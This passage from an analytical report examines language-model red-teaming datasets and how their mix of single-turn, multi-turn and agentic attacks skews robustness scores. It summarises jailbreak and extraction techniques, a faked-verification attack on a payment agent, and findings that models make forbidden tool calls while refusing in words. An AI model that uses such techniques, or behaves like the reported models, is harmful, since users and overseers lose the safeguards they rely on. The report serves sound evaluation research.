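| Jailbreaks found in the wild | 2023 | 1,405 | Prompt | Single-turn | Scraping | Shen and colleagues |
| Test set built from those jailbreaks | 2023 | 107,250 | Test sample | Single-turn | Prompts combined with questions | Shen and colleagues |
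| HackAPrompt | 2023 | 601,757 | Prompt | Single-turn | Public contest | *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* |
| Tensor Trust | 2023 | 126,808 | Attack message | Single-turn | Online game | Toyer and colleagues |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 | Goal | Depends on the method applied | Researchers, by hand | Mazeika and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 | Goal | Depends on the method applied | 55 new, 45 reused | Chao and colleagues |
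| WildJailbreak, harmful jailbreaks only | 2024 | 82,728 | Prompt | Single-turn | Language models | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| AgentDojo | 2024 | 97 | Task | Agentic | Researchers | *ShellBench* |
| Gray Swan agent contest | 2025 | 4,700 | Selected attack | Agentic | Public contest | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
| Italian student contest | 2025 | 1,364 | Conversation | About three attack messages on average | Students | *Guarding the Guardrails* |
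| Strategies combined with seed prompts | 2026 | 114,000 | Prompt | Single-turn | Program | Hossain and colleagues |
| ToolHazard | 2026 | 87 | Task | Agentic | Language models | Mou and colleagues |

Only the agentic rows involve tools. The five rows with more than 50,000 items are all single-turn. The largest set of conversations has 38,961 items and the largest agentic set has 4,700. The table lists well-known collections rather than a random sample, so it cannot show what share of the field is single-turn.

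The numbers in the items column should not be added together, because their units differ. The 510 goals in HarmBench become attacks only when a tester applies methods to them. Applying five methods once to each of the 400 text goals would make 2,000 attacks, and the mix of techniques would depend entirely on which five the tester picked. The tester has less choice about the number of turns, because Mazeika and colleagues define a test case as one input that produces one completion. The standard procedure therefore yields single-turn attacks, even though the goals would also suit conversations.

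A dataset's reported size can also include items that are not attacks. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, but nearly half of the prompts are harmless and are included to stop a model from refusing too much. Another 50,050 are plain harmful requests with no jailbreak technique. That leaves the 82,728 jailbreaks in the table, a little under a third of the dataset.

### How multiplication makes large datasets

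Hossain and colleagues made their 114,000 attacks with a program that applied each of 912 rewriting strategies to each of 125 seed prompts. The strategies came from WildJailbreak and the seeds from JailBreakV-28K, both older collections. One more seed prompt would add 912 attacks, more than the 537 successful conversations that experienced human attackers produced for Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks.

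Six language models voted to assign each seed prompt to one of 14 kinds of cyberattack, and every attack made from that seed got the same label. The labels for the whole dataset therefore come from 125 decisions, and one wrong decision puts 912 attacks in the wrong category.

The number of independent test results is probably far below 114,000. As an illustration, if results for attacks from the same seed had a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 1,240. This calculation leaves out the strategies that attacks also share, which could lower the number further.

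Shen and colleagues also used multiplication to get from 1,405 scraped jailbreaks to 107,250 test samples. They sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording, took five from each of the 11 largest groups, and combined those 55 prompts with 390 forbidden questions written by GPT-4. They then sent each combination to the model five times:

55 × 390 × 5 = 107,250

The test set contains 21,450 different texts built on 55 jailbreaks, about 4% of those collected. Repeating the texts helps measure how much a model's answers vary by chance, but it does not make the attacks more varied.

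Multiplying requests by strategies is a sensible design for some purposes. Hossain and colleagues wanted to rank strategies for each kind of cyberattack, and trying every strategy on the same 125 requests makes the comparison fairer. The design becomes a problem when someone treats the resulting grid as a sample of the attacks a system might face and computes an overall score from it.

Language models can also produce attacks in bulk without reusing the same few components so often. WildJailbreak has 82,728 jailbreaks based on 50,050 plain harmful requests, fewer than two per request on average. Each jailbreak combines two to seven tactics drawn at random from a large pool, so the dataset is easy to extend but much less repetitive than a full grid of combinations.

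#### Single-turn attacks passed from one dataset to the next

The 2026 release also shows how a dataset can inherit a restriction from the data it reuses. *WildTeaming at Scale* looked for jailbreak tactics in two large logs of real chatbot conversations, but searched only the single-turn ones. Filtering left about 16,850 prompts, in which GPT-4 found roughly 105,000 uses of tactics. Merging similar tactics left 5,688 distinct ones, which the paper used to write WildJailbreak. Two years later, Hossain and colleagues took their 912 strategies from WildJailbreak.

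Tactics that appear only in longer conversations had little chance of getting through the first step. This is a documented case in which copying from an older dataset preserved its imbalance. But the newer dataset is single-turn by choice. Hossain and colleagues explicitly exclude multi-turn attacks, arguing that single messages allow a clearer analysis of how wording gets past a model's safeguards.

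#### Size and variety

The same GPT-4 procedure gives a rough comparison of variety across other collections. It found 280 distinct tactics in 1,400 prompts from TrustLLM, a benchmark that uses fixed jailbreak templates. It found 510 in 666 of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues scraped, but only 66 in a sample of 500 queries from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic training dataset.

Scraped attacks are among the easiest to collect, yet in this comparison they were the most varied relative to their number. This is likely in part because they are long enough to combine several tactics. Shen and colleagues found that the average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, and GPT-4 counted between six and seven tactics per prompt. A dataset of easily collected attacks can therefore include many techniques and still have no conversations or agents.

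### Are single-turn extraction attacks overrepresented?

A narrower claim is that datasets contain too many single-turn extraction attacks. Whether this is true depends on the definition of extraction. If it includes getting any forbidden content out of a model, nearly every attack on a chatbot's safety training counts, and the claim is almost true by definition. Counting only attempts to get a secret or a hidden system prompt is more informative. Public contests are the best place to look for these attempts, because several have made extracting a secret the goal.

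HackAPrompt gave entrants ten challenges. In each one, the entrant's text went into a slot in the operator's prompt and the model replied once, so every attack was a single message. The entrant won if the model printed a set phrase or a hidden key, and shorter prompts earned more points. The organisers collected 560,161 prompts from the practice page and 41,596 from formal submissions.

Most of HackAPrompt, however, probably consists of attempts to override instructions rather than extract hidden text. The second challenge required entrants to extract a hidden key, but the seventh and ninth, on which they spent the most effort, banned words that appear in the set phrase, which suggests that the goal was to print the phrase. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* treats the phrase as a harmless stand-in for harmful text or a malicious command.

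Tensor Trust is a closer test because it allows both kinds of attack. Each player protects an account with instructions and a secret access code, and other players try to make the model say "access granted". An attacker can extract the code and enter it, or can override the instructions without the code, which Toyer and colleagues call hijacking. They used simple rules to identify 2,326 likely extraction attacks and 1,586 likely hijacking attacks, so extraction made up 59% of the two groups combined.

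The rules were stricter for hijacking attacks than for extraction attacks. A hijacking attack had to have been tried on more than one account and have succeeded against at least one, while an extraction attack only had to reveal the code or be followed immediately by the attacker entering it. Together, the two groups cover less than 6% of the dataset's 69,906 distinct attacks. The researchers then paired the attacks with good defences, kept the pairs in which the attack worked on at least two of three models, and removed poor pairs by hand. The final benchmarks have 569 extraction items and 775 hijacking items, which lowers the extraction share to 42%.

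Even the single-turn label needs care in this game, because extracting a code and then entering it takes two messages, which the published list counts separately. The dataset records who sent each message and when, so researchers can reconstruct these sequences.

Some contests are entirely about extraction. Röttger and colleagues include Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which players try to make a model reveal a secret password at each level. The early contests strongly support the claim about single-turn attacks, but the evidence they provide for the claim about extraction is mixed.

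The HackAPrompt team chose goals that a program could check and that would not require the model to write anything truly harmful. Toyer and colleagues chose a simple text comparison to avoid complicated rules and subjective judgments. These stated reasons are direct evidence that ease of judging influences what goes into a dataset. They help explain the interest in both secret codes and set phrases, which are equally easy to check.

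### What human attackers choose

*Guarding the Guardrails* describes a contest in which students attacked a small Italian language model and had time to do so over a conversation. The researchers labelled every technique in each of the 1,364 conversations. Impersonation and fictional scenarios, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules, appeared in 696 conversations (51.0%), and techniques that give the model conflicting goals appeared in 624 (45.7%). Most conversations had more than one label, so the shares for all techniques add up to well over 100%.

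Techniques that take more preparation or patience were less common. The students disguised the text through spelling, encoding or another language in 139 conversations. In 198, they used a family of techniques that includes leading the model step by step toward a harmful answer. In another 110, they asked without using any technique.

This suggests that human attackers also prefer easy techniques, so paying or recruiting people does not guarantee a balanced set of methods. The evidence is weak, though, because nobody measured how much effort each technique took. Students may also have chosen impersonation because it worked, since it succeeded in 15.1% of conversations, compared with 13.6% overall. The family that includes gradual escalation had a slightly higher success rate, 17.2%, but it was used in only 198 conversations. The margin of error is therefore about five percentage points, so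 it was not clearly a better method.

The organisers of this contest assigned the tasks, so the mix of goals is weak evidence of what attackers want. Two of the nine tasks were extraction tasks, one for a hidden word and one for parts of the system prompt.

Tensor Trust adds evidence that people copy each other's attacks. When the game opened, most players asked the model directly for what they wanted. Many later adopted one effective role-play, and then a trick based on an unusual word that the model handled badly. Players could see successful attacks on their own accounts and reuse useful parts. Because the leading players kept using the same attacks on poorly defended accounts, Toyer and colleagues added restrictions, such as a ban on vowels, to encourage variety.

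About 45% of the 126,808 attacks in the game repeat a text that was already in the dataset. Some of these repeats occurred because players sometimes had to enter a correct code more than once before the model accepted it. Still, a dataset written by people can contain a lot of repetition even without a template.

### Collections that do not fit the pattern

Anthropic's 2022 collection is the clearest example of a large dataset that isn't limited to single-turn attacks. Many of its items are open-ended conversations, though it also includes some single messages and filled-in templates. Ganguli and colleagues gathered it before most of the bulk collections in the table existed.

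Anthropic's collection is a weaker counterexample to the idea that cheap attacks fill datasets. At the Mechanical Turk rate of $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, the whole collection would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in wages, though the real figure would differ because some workers earned a higher hourly rate. The collection therefore shows that conversations can be numerous when they are cheap, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would pay for the same number from experienced attackers. Outsiders also cannot easily check how varied the techniques are because, according to *Guarding the Guardrails*, Anthropic labelled them but did not release the labels.

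The Gray Swan contest shows that prize money and volunteers can produce agentic attacks in very large numbers once somebody has built the environments. It drew 1.8 million attempts, about two and a half times as many as HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust combined. But the organisers kept only 4,700 attacks for their benchmark, about one in 380 attempts. The benchmark is about 4% of the size of the 2026 release by Hossain and colleagues.

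A single large collection can make up most of a pooled dataset. If a developer combined the 114,000 attacks from 2026 with the 1,364 Italian conversations and the 4,700 agentic attacks from the Gray Swan benchmark, the 2026 attacks would make up about 95% of the total.

| Pool | Total items | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three collections | 120,064 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
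| The same three plus Anthropic's conversations | 159,025 | 72% | 25% | 3% |

Adding the Anthropic collection lowers the single-turn share from 95% to 72%. The true share would be somewhat higher, because this calculation counts every Anthropic and Italian conversation as multi-turn. The agentic share is small in both pools. Claims about what "red-teaming data" contains depend heavily on which of the few very large collections are included.

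### No census by collection cost

Nobody seems to have published a census of attack datasets by how much effort the attacks took to collect. The nearest thing is *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues 129 public datasets of general prompts, with more than 673 million entries on subjects from business to medicine. Two of the researchers independently labelled how each dataset was produced and whether it contained single instructions or conversations. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81 for the production method and 0.86 for the form.

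A similar catalogue of attack datasets therefore looks feasible, but it would not show how much effort the attacks took to generate. Zhang and colleagues give each dataset one main label for these features, so a collection with 95% single messages and 5% conversations would get the same label as one with no conversations. Labels for the production method also group together attacks that take very different amounts of effort. Both WildJailbreak and attacks found by automated search are machine-generated, but *WildTeaming at Scale* estimates that GCG, which searches for effective strings of characters, needs about 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor to produce 30 candidate attacks for one request. The method behind WildJailbreak needed fewer than three attempts on average to find a first successful attack on each of four open models.

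## Whether costly attacks find failures that cheap ones miss

The mix of attack types in a dataset affects its overall success rate only if the types succeed at different rates. If single-turn, multi-turn and agentic attacks all succeeded 20% of the time on the same goals, the overall rate would be 20% whether the dataset was 95% single-turn or evenly split. But types with equal success rates can still find different failures. If two types each succeeded on a different 20 of 100 goals, a developer who tested with only one type would miss 20 failures.

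Attacks that are harder to generate find failures that easier ones miss. But many published comparisons of multi-message and single-message attacks don't separate the effect of using several messages from the effects of human skill, extra attempts and lenient judging. The evidence is clearer for tool use, because models often use tools to carry out requests that they refuse in chat.

### Human conversations against automated single messages

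In August 2024, Li and colleagues reported a large gap between human conversations and automated attacks. Experienced attackers pursued 240 goals from HarmBench in conversations with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defences. The fourth, CYGNET, is closed-source, so they took its automated results from its developers' paper.

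| Defence | Human conversations | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues summarise their results as a human success rate above 70% against defences that automated single-turn attacks broke at single-digit rates. That fits LAT and CYGNET. But human attackers reached only about 52% on RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, since for 68.3% of the goals at least one of them worked.

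The two kinds of test also rank the defences differently. CYGNET looks safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often, though the CYGNET figures come from two different set-ups. A developer who relied only on automated scores might therefore choose the defence that people find easier to break.

The human and automated attacks differed in several ways. Up to three people worked on each goal, with no limit on messages and a choice of three temperatures (settings that control how random a model's replies are). The automated attacks had a single turn and a fixed amount of computing, but two of the six could use the model's internal workings, which the people could not see. About 8% of the human successes on HarmBench goals took only one message, so part of the advantage came from the people rather than from having more turns. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results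 as a one-to-one comparison.

Li and colleagues released a dataset of 537 conversations, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. It contains only successes, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how often such conversations succeed. A developer who replays it on a new model learns whether attacks that beat older defences still work, but the stored messages cannot adapt to the new model's replies. The release also omits some successful attacks. The rates in the table imply about 685 successes on the HarmBench goals alone, and Li and colleagues removed many items on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before publishing.

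### The same text in one message or several

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (September 2024), Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues removed most of these differences. They disguised harmful requests and sent each one to a model twice, once as a single message and once split across several. They tested 382 such pairs on eight models and labelled the replies by hand. On average, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split versions 24.1%.

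The gap between single-message and multi-message attacks is small on average but larger on individual models. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages, so a developer who tested it with single messages alone would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only in a single message. Of those that succeeded against GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only in a single message, and none worked only over several.

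These percentages are probably based on very few cases. The Claude figures are consistent with counts of five and one out of twelve successful attacks, and the test had only about 48 pairs per model. If those are the counts, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five even if neither format worked better.

Chance can also make two equally good formats appear to find different failures. Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt once per format and mention random variation as a limitation. Suppose that every prompt has the same probability p of success in both formats. Among the pairs with at least one success, the share in which only one format succeeds is

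2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

If each attempt independently succeeds 24% of the time, 86% of the prompts that work at least once in two attempts will work only once. The real figure would be lower, because some prompts nearly always work and others never do. Still, a high share of prompts that work in only one format is weak evidence that the formats find different failures until someone sends the single-message version twice and counts how often the results differ.

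The 3.1-point gap between the averages is uncertain for the same reason. If half of the successful attacks worked in only one format, as they did on Claude 3 Opus, the margin of error for the gap would be about four points.

The test may also understate the difference, because some of the models could not follow the disguised text. GPT-3.5 understood only 25.0% of the single messages and 16.7% of the split versions. Among attacks that the models understood, success averaged 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for split ones. Newer models would presumably understand more of both, so the gap might be wider today.

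The result reversed when Gibbs and colleagues tested filters, which are separate programs that check users' messages for harm. Their own filter, running on GPT-4, blocked every attack that was split across several messages but let 14.1% of the single-message versions through. Splitting an attack may have made it easier to catch because the filter blocks a conversation if any message in it looks harmful.

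Because Gibbs and colleagues fixed every message in advance, their test measures the effect of splitting a text but not of reacting to replies. Other comparisons of one message with several have mixed results. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations exposed more failures than single messages aimed at the same harmful goals, but *M2S* (2025) suggests that conversations condensed into one message can succeed about as often. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an automated attacker reached a peak success rate of 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns against a system that used tools.

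### How much comes from extra attempts

A long conversation gives an attacker several chances to get a harmful reply. Repeating a single message does too, because a model with some randomness in its replies may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that works 3.5% of the time will therefore succeed at least once in 50 tries with a probability of 83%.

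Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests, with no attack technique applied, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent each request 50 times at a high temperature, and the judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for the same model with one reply per request. Their best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of their others stayed below 60%.

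The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so they are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were not really harmful, so the 83% does not measure danger. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly asked for something the provider's policy forbade. The test also covers only one model, so it does not show how well repetition works against current models.

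A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which researchers compared an 89% success rate for their own method with 31% for the search method GCG. The first figure used the best of 392 replies to each request, while the second used a single reply. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

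The same problem affects comparisons between multi-turn methods. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated methods on 159 HarmBench goals. It first gave each method its original budget, up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then limited all five to ten exchanges and the same number of retries. It also compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table shows the success rates against GPT-5.

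| Method | Own budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Giving the attacks equal budgets cut CoA's success rate by 35 points and barely changed Crescendo's. Changing the judge had an even larger effect on some methods. FITD's rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% with its budget unchanged, so most of its apparent successes against GPT-5 depended on a lenient judge. With both controls, Crescendo rose from last place to second, and FITD dropped from second place to last.

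Adapting to the target's replies, rather than search, does seem to make an attack stronger. XTeaming and Crescendo write each message in response to the target's last reply, while the other three methods plan their messages in advance. Under the strictest conditions, XTeaming and Crescendo had the highest rates on all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested. However, the methods also differ in other ways.

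Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of one fixed strategy with runs that each followed a different prepared strategy. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate sooner, but both approaches ended at similar rates. A dataset built from many named strategies might therefore contain few failures that repeated runs of a single good strategy would miss.

The study shows that some published success rates for multi-turn attacks are far too high to compare directly with single-turn rates. It includes no single-turn attacks, so it cannot show how much of an advantage multi-turn attacks keep when budgets and judges are equal.

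### When one technique accounts for the gain

Attacks may succeed more often on average when they use several messages instead of one, but almost all of that gain can come from a single technique. The clearest example is *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a benchmark from a company that develops authorisation checks for AI agents. In a public contest, people tried to persuade a payment agent to send money to recipients its policy did not allow. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including current ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the whole sequence of messages.

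The record of executed payments shows where the money went, so the benchmark needs no judge to decide whether an attack worked. The figures here come from models without the company's own check, under policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others.

Faking data, such as a confirmation that the recipient had passed verification, succeeded in 112 of 2,183 runs when the model received all the messages, up from 1 in 2,184. Success rates for most other techniques barely changed. Claims of authority rose from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666, and plain requests for a transfer rose from 1 in 13,188 to 3 in 12,730. Four of the nine categories had no successes in either format.

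Across all categories, the success rate rose nearly fourteenfold, from 0.025% to 0.35%. Without the faked data, it about doubled, from 0.024% to 0.051%, based on only 9 and 18 successes. The large ratio is therefore weak evidence about conversations in general.

The successes were also concentrated among a few attackers. In eight contest sessions, 103 attempts produced 111 of the 130 multi-turn successes, and these affected only seven of the 14 models. Without those eight sessions, Uchibeke would have found almost no benefit from replaying whole conversations. A small sample of labor-intensive attacks can therefore easily miss the one technique that makes them worth collecting.

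The single-turn rate in this test is probably too low, because the last message of a conversation may make little sense alone, and someone limited to one message would have written a fuller one. The multi-turn rate may also be too low, because the replayed messages were written in reply to a different model and were not adapted to the new one.

### The same requests in chat and with tools

The best controlled comparisons of chat and agentic attacks are recent. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave eight open models the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. When the models had suitable tools and an instruction to use them, every model's refusal rate fell, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

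Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted how far they would fall when the models had tools. In chat, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests and Gemma 4 12B refused 93.5%, so a chat test would rate them about equally safe. With tools, Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma refused 78.0%.

Rodríguez and colleagues added the parts of the agentic setting one at a time to see which mattered. A system prompt that described the model as an agent had little consistent effect on its own. Making the tools visible lowered refusal on all eight models, even when the researchers told them to answer in ordinary English. With the standard agent prompt, this step accounted for 35% to 88% of the total fall in refusal.

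In another part of the test, an automated attack had the same number of search steps with tools as in chat, and it used only requests that the model had refused in both settings. It succeeded more often with tools on all seven models in this part. On Qwen3 8B, it succeeded on 92% of the requests with tools and 25% in chat. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about a dozen requests per model, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

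The main refusal comparison is not perfectly matched either. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the underlying request the same but varied the instructions around it. They also used a language model to detect refusals in chat and a program to look for harmful tool calls in the agentic setting. These differences could explain some of the gap.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) reports a second matched test. The researchers wrote 384 sets of matched harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law and tried them on five open models. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data. The last column of the table covers only the requests that a model had refused in chat.

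| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Refused in chat but unsafe with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Three of the five models made unsafe tool calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. These two rates measure different things, because a model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. But even on those three models, the tool test found failures that the chat test had missed. Gemma 3, for example, made an unsafe call on 13.2% of the requests it had refused in chat. Adding agentic items to a dataset could therefore lower the overall attack success rate and still reveal new failures.

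Command R's low rate of unsafe calls partly reflects how much less it uses tools in general, so it is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. The model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Most of these failures occurred without an elaborate attack. Gupta and colleagues also tested a version of each request with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. This raised the share in the last column from 51.9% to 65.7% on Qwen3, but left it at 22.9% on Llama and lowered it slightly on Gemma.

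Agentic tests must check what a model does as well as what it writes. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026 and found that each sometimes refused in words but also made the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made the forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in words. A judge who read only the final message would have counted all 211 as safe.

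These tests also make the link between an attack's cost and what it finds less clear. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in model fees for roughly 17,500 runs, or less than a cent each, not counting the work of writing the tools and checks. Rodríguez et al. and Gupta et al. judged the tool calls a model wrote, which does not require a working bank or hospital system. So a team on a small budget can test whether a model will carry out a harmful request from its own user.

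Planted instructions still need a fuller test environment, and they have no obvious equivalent in an ordinary chat. These matched tests use harmful requests from the user, so they provide little evidence about whether planted instructions find failures that chat attacks miss.

### How to design a fair test

No published test seems to compare single-turn, multi-turn and agentic attacks on equal terms. Such a test would try the same goals with every type of attack, using a version suited to each. The single message should contain everything needed to understand the request, and the conversation should respond to the target's replies. Condensing every finished conversation, successful or not, into one message would help separate the effect of its content from the effect of its format. Each tool-use request should also be tried in a chat without tools.

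The comparison should also control for the number of attempts. One reasonable rule is to allow every attack type the same number of replies from the target, so that ten conversations with five replies each are compared with 50 single messages. Repeatedly sending the unmodified request should be included as one of the attack types. Plotting success against the number of replies would show whether one type finds more failures or only finds them sooner.

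Comparing attacks at equal spending is more practical and may give a different result. At illustrative prices of $1 for a single-message attack and $25 for a multi-turn conversation, a team could buy 25 single messages for each conversation. If each message had an independent 3% chance of success on every goal, 25 messages would succeed at least once 53% of the time, beating a conversation that works 40% of the time. But if single messages could succeed on only a tenth of the goals, repeating them could not raise their overall success rate above 10%.

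The same judge should rate every type of attack without knowing which type produced the reply. Judging every reply in a conversation gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, a conversation with ten harmless replies has an 18% chance of being wrongly counted as a successful attack. The judge could instead rate one chosen reply from each attempt, or people could check every apparent success. If the model being attacked can use tools, a program should check what it did with them. In APort Vault, one of two language-model judges missed more than a third of the forbidden payments that the payment records confirmed.

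Researchers should keep the failed attempts and, for each pair of attack types, count the goals on which both succeeded, only the first did, only the second did, and neither did. The counts of goals on which only one type succeeded show whether the attacks find different failures. Running each type twice shows how much disagreement to expect from chance alone. Detecting small differences requires a large test. If two formats disagree on 15% of goals, as those in the 2024 paired test may have, measuring the gap between their success rates to within 1.5 points takes about 2,600 pairs.

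Finally, studies should report results separately for each technique, along with the number of people or sessions that produced them. If one technique accounts for most of the successes, as the faked data did for the payment agents, studies should also report the comparison without that technique.

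## How the mix of attacks changes an overall robustness score

Because types of attack succeed at different rates, a dataset's mix affects every overall score computed from it. Suppose that stratum k has n_k of a dataset's n items, and that s_k of those items succeed against a system. If p_k = n_k/n is the stratum's share and a_k = s_k/n_k is its success rate, then the overall score is

S = Σ s_k / n = Σ p_k a_k

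The overall score is therefore a weighted average, and the dataset's makers set the weights, often without meaning to, by collecting more of one kind of attack than another.

People who use a score usually have a question in mind, such as how often a company's chatbot would fail against the attacks it is likely to face. The question implies a target mix with shares W_k, and the score that answers it is Σ W_k a_k. The error due to the mix is the difference between the two scores:

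E = Σ (p_k − W_k) a_k

The error depends on the question. Two companies with different products can read the same score and be misled by different amounts.

The error is zero when the dataset mix matches the target mix. It is also zero when every stratum has the same success rate, because the differences p_k − W_k add up to zero. Errors from different strata can also cancel by chance, but they may not cancel for another system.

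With only two strata, the formula reduces to

E = (p_1 − W_1)(a_1 − a_2)

If stratum 1 is single-turn attacks and the dataset has too many of them, the score is too low when those attacks succeed less often than the attacks in the other stratum, and the system looks safer than it is. The error reverses when single-turn attacks succeed more often. With more than two strata, the system looks less safe than it is when the overrepresented attacks are, on balance, the more successful ones.

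The error is at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest success rates, where D is half the sum of the absolute differences |p_k − W_k|. D is the share of the dataset that would have to move to another stratum to reach the target mix, and moving an item changes its expected contribution by at most that gap. A lopsided mix therefore has little effect on the score if all the rates are close together.

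### Two systems that swap places

An invented dataset has 900 single-turn, 80 multi-turn and 20 agentic attacks. Two systems fail on different parts of it.

| System | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Agentic | Score with the dataset mix | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 50% | 6.0% | 30.7% |
| B | 8% | 20% | 25% | 9.3% | 17.7% |

System A fails on 18 + 32 + 10 = 60 attacks and system B fails on 72 + 16 + 5 = 93, so A looks safer overall, even though B fails half as often as A on conversations and agentic attacks. B's 54 additional single-turn failures outweigh its 21 fewer failures on the other two types.

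If the three strata had equal shares, B would score higher than A. Relative to that target, the dataset mix overstates A's robustness by 24.7 points and B's by 8.4. The order reverses because these errors differ by 16.3 points, which is more than A's 3.3-point lead under the dataset mix.

The reversal doesn't require equal shares. Suppose that the multi-turn and agentic attacks keep their 80:20 split, and let s be the single-turn share. On the other attacks combined, A fails 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42% of the time and B fails 21%. The two scores are equal when

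2s + 42(1 − s) = 8s + 21(1 − s)

which gives s = 21/27, or 77.8%. Above that share A looks safer, and below it B does. In general, the threshold is B's advantage on the other attacks (21 points) divided by the sum of that advantage and A's advantage on single-turn attacks (6 points).

The right shares depend on the product and may not be equal. If a product accepts one message at a time and has no tools, only the single-turn column applies and A is the better choice. The overall score is misleading when someone uses it to choose a model for long conversations or tool use.

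If two systems face the same mix of attacks, changing that mix can reverse their ranking only if each is better in at least one stratum, because a system that is better in every stratum has the better overall score under any mix.

### Commercial models under three mixes

Data published by Cisco, a networking and security company, can be used to check whether such reversals happen with real models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each model and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. They report the single-turn and multi-turn success rates separately, so readers can calculate an overall score for any mix of the two.

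The table compares scores under three mixes of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, based on Cisco's own numbers. Counting each conversation as one item makes the collection 95% single-turn, about the same share as in the equal-budget example near the start. Counting each multi-turn attack as one item lowers the single-turn share to 81%. The third mix gives single-turn and multi-turn resistance equal weight, as Cisco's public leaderboard does according to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley's announcement. The table covers the nine models for which Conley and Chang's discussion gives both the single-turn and multi-turn rates, or one of them and the gap between the two. The scores are recalculated from those rates, with each model's rank in brackets.

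| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | 95:5 mix | 81:19 mix | 50:50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 2.6% (1) | 3.9% (1) | 6.7% (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 3.8% (2) | 6.9% (2) | 13.7% (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 5.7% (3) | 8.3% (3) | 14.1% (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 20.9% (4) | 28.6% (5) | 45.7% (6) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 25.0% (5) | 27.7% (4) | 33.7% (5) |
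| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 32.7% (6) | 29.1% (6) | 21.0% (4) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 36.9% (7) | 44.4% (7) | 61.2% (9) |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 61.9% (8) | 57.0% (8) | 46.2% (7) |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 63.2% (9) | 58.4% (9) | 47.9% (8) |

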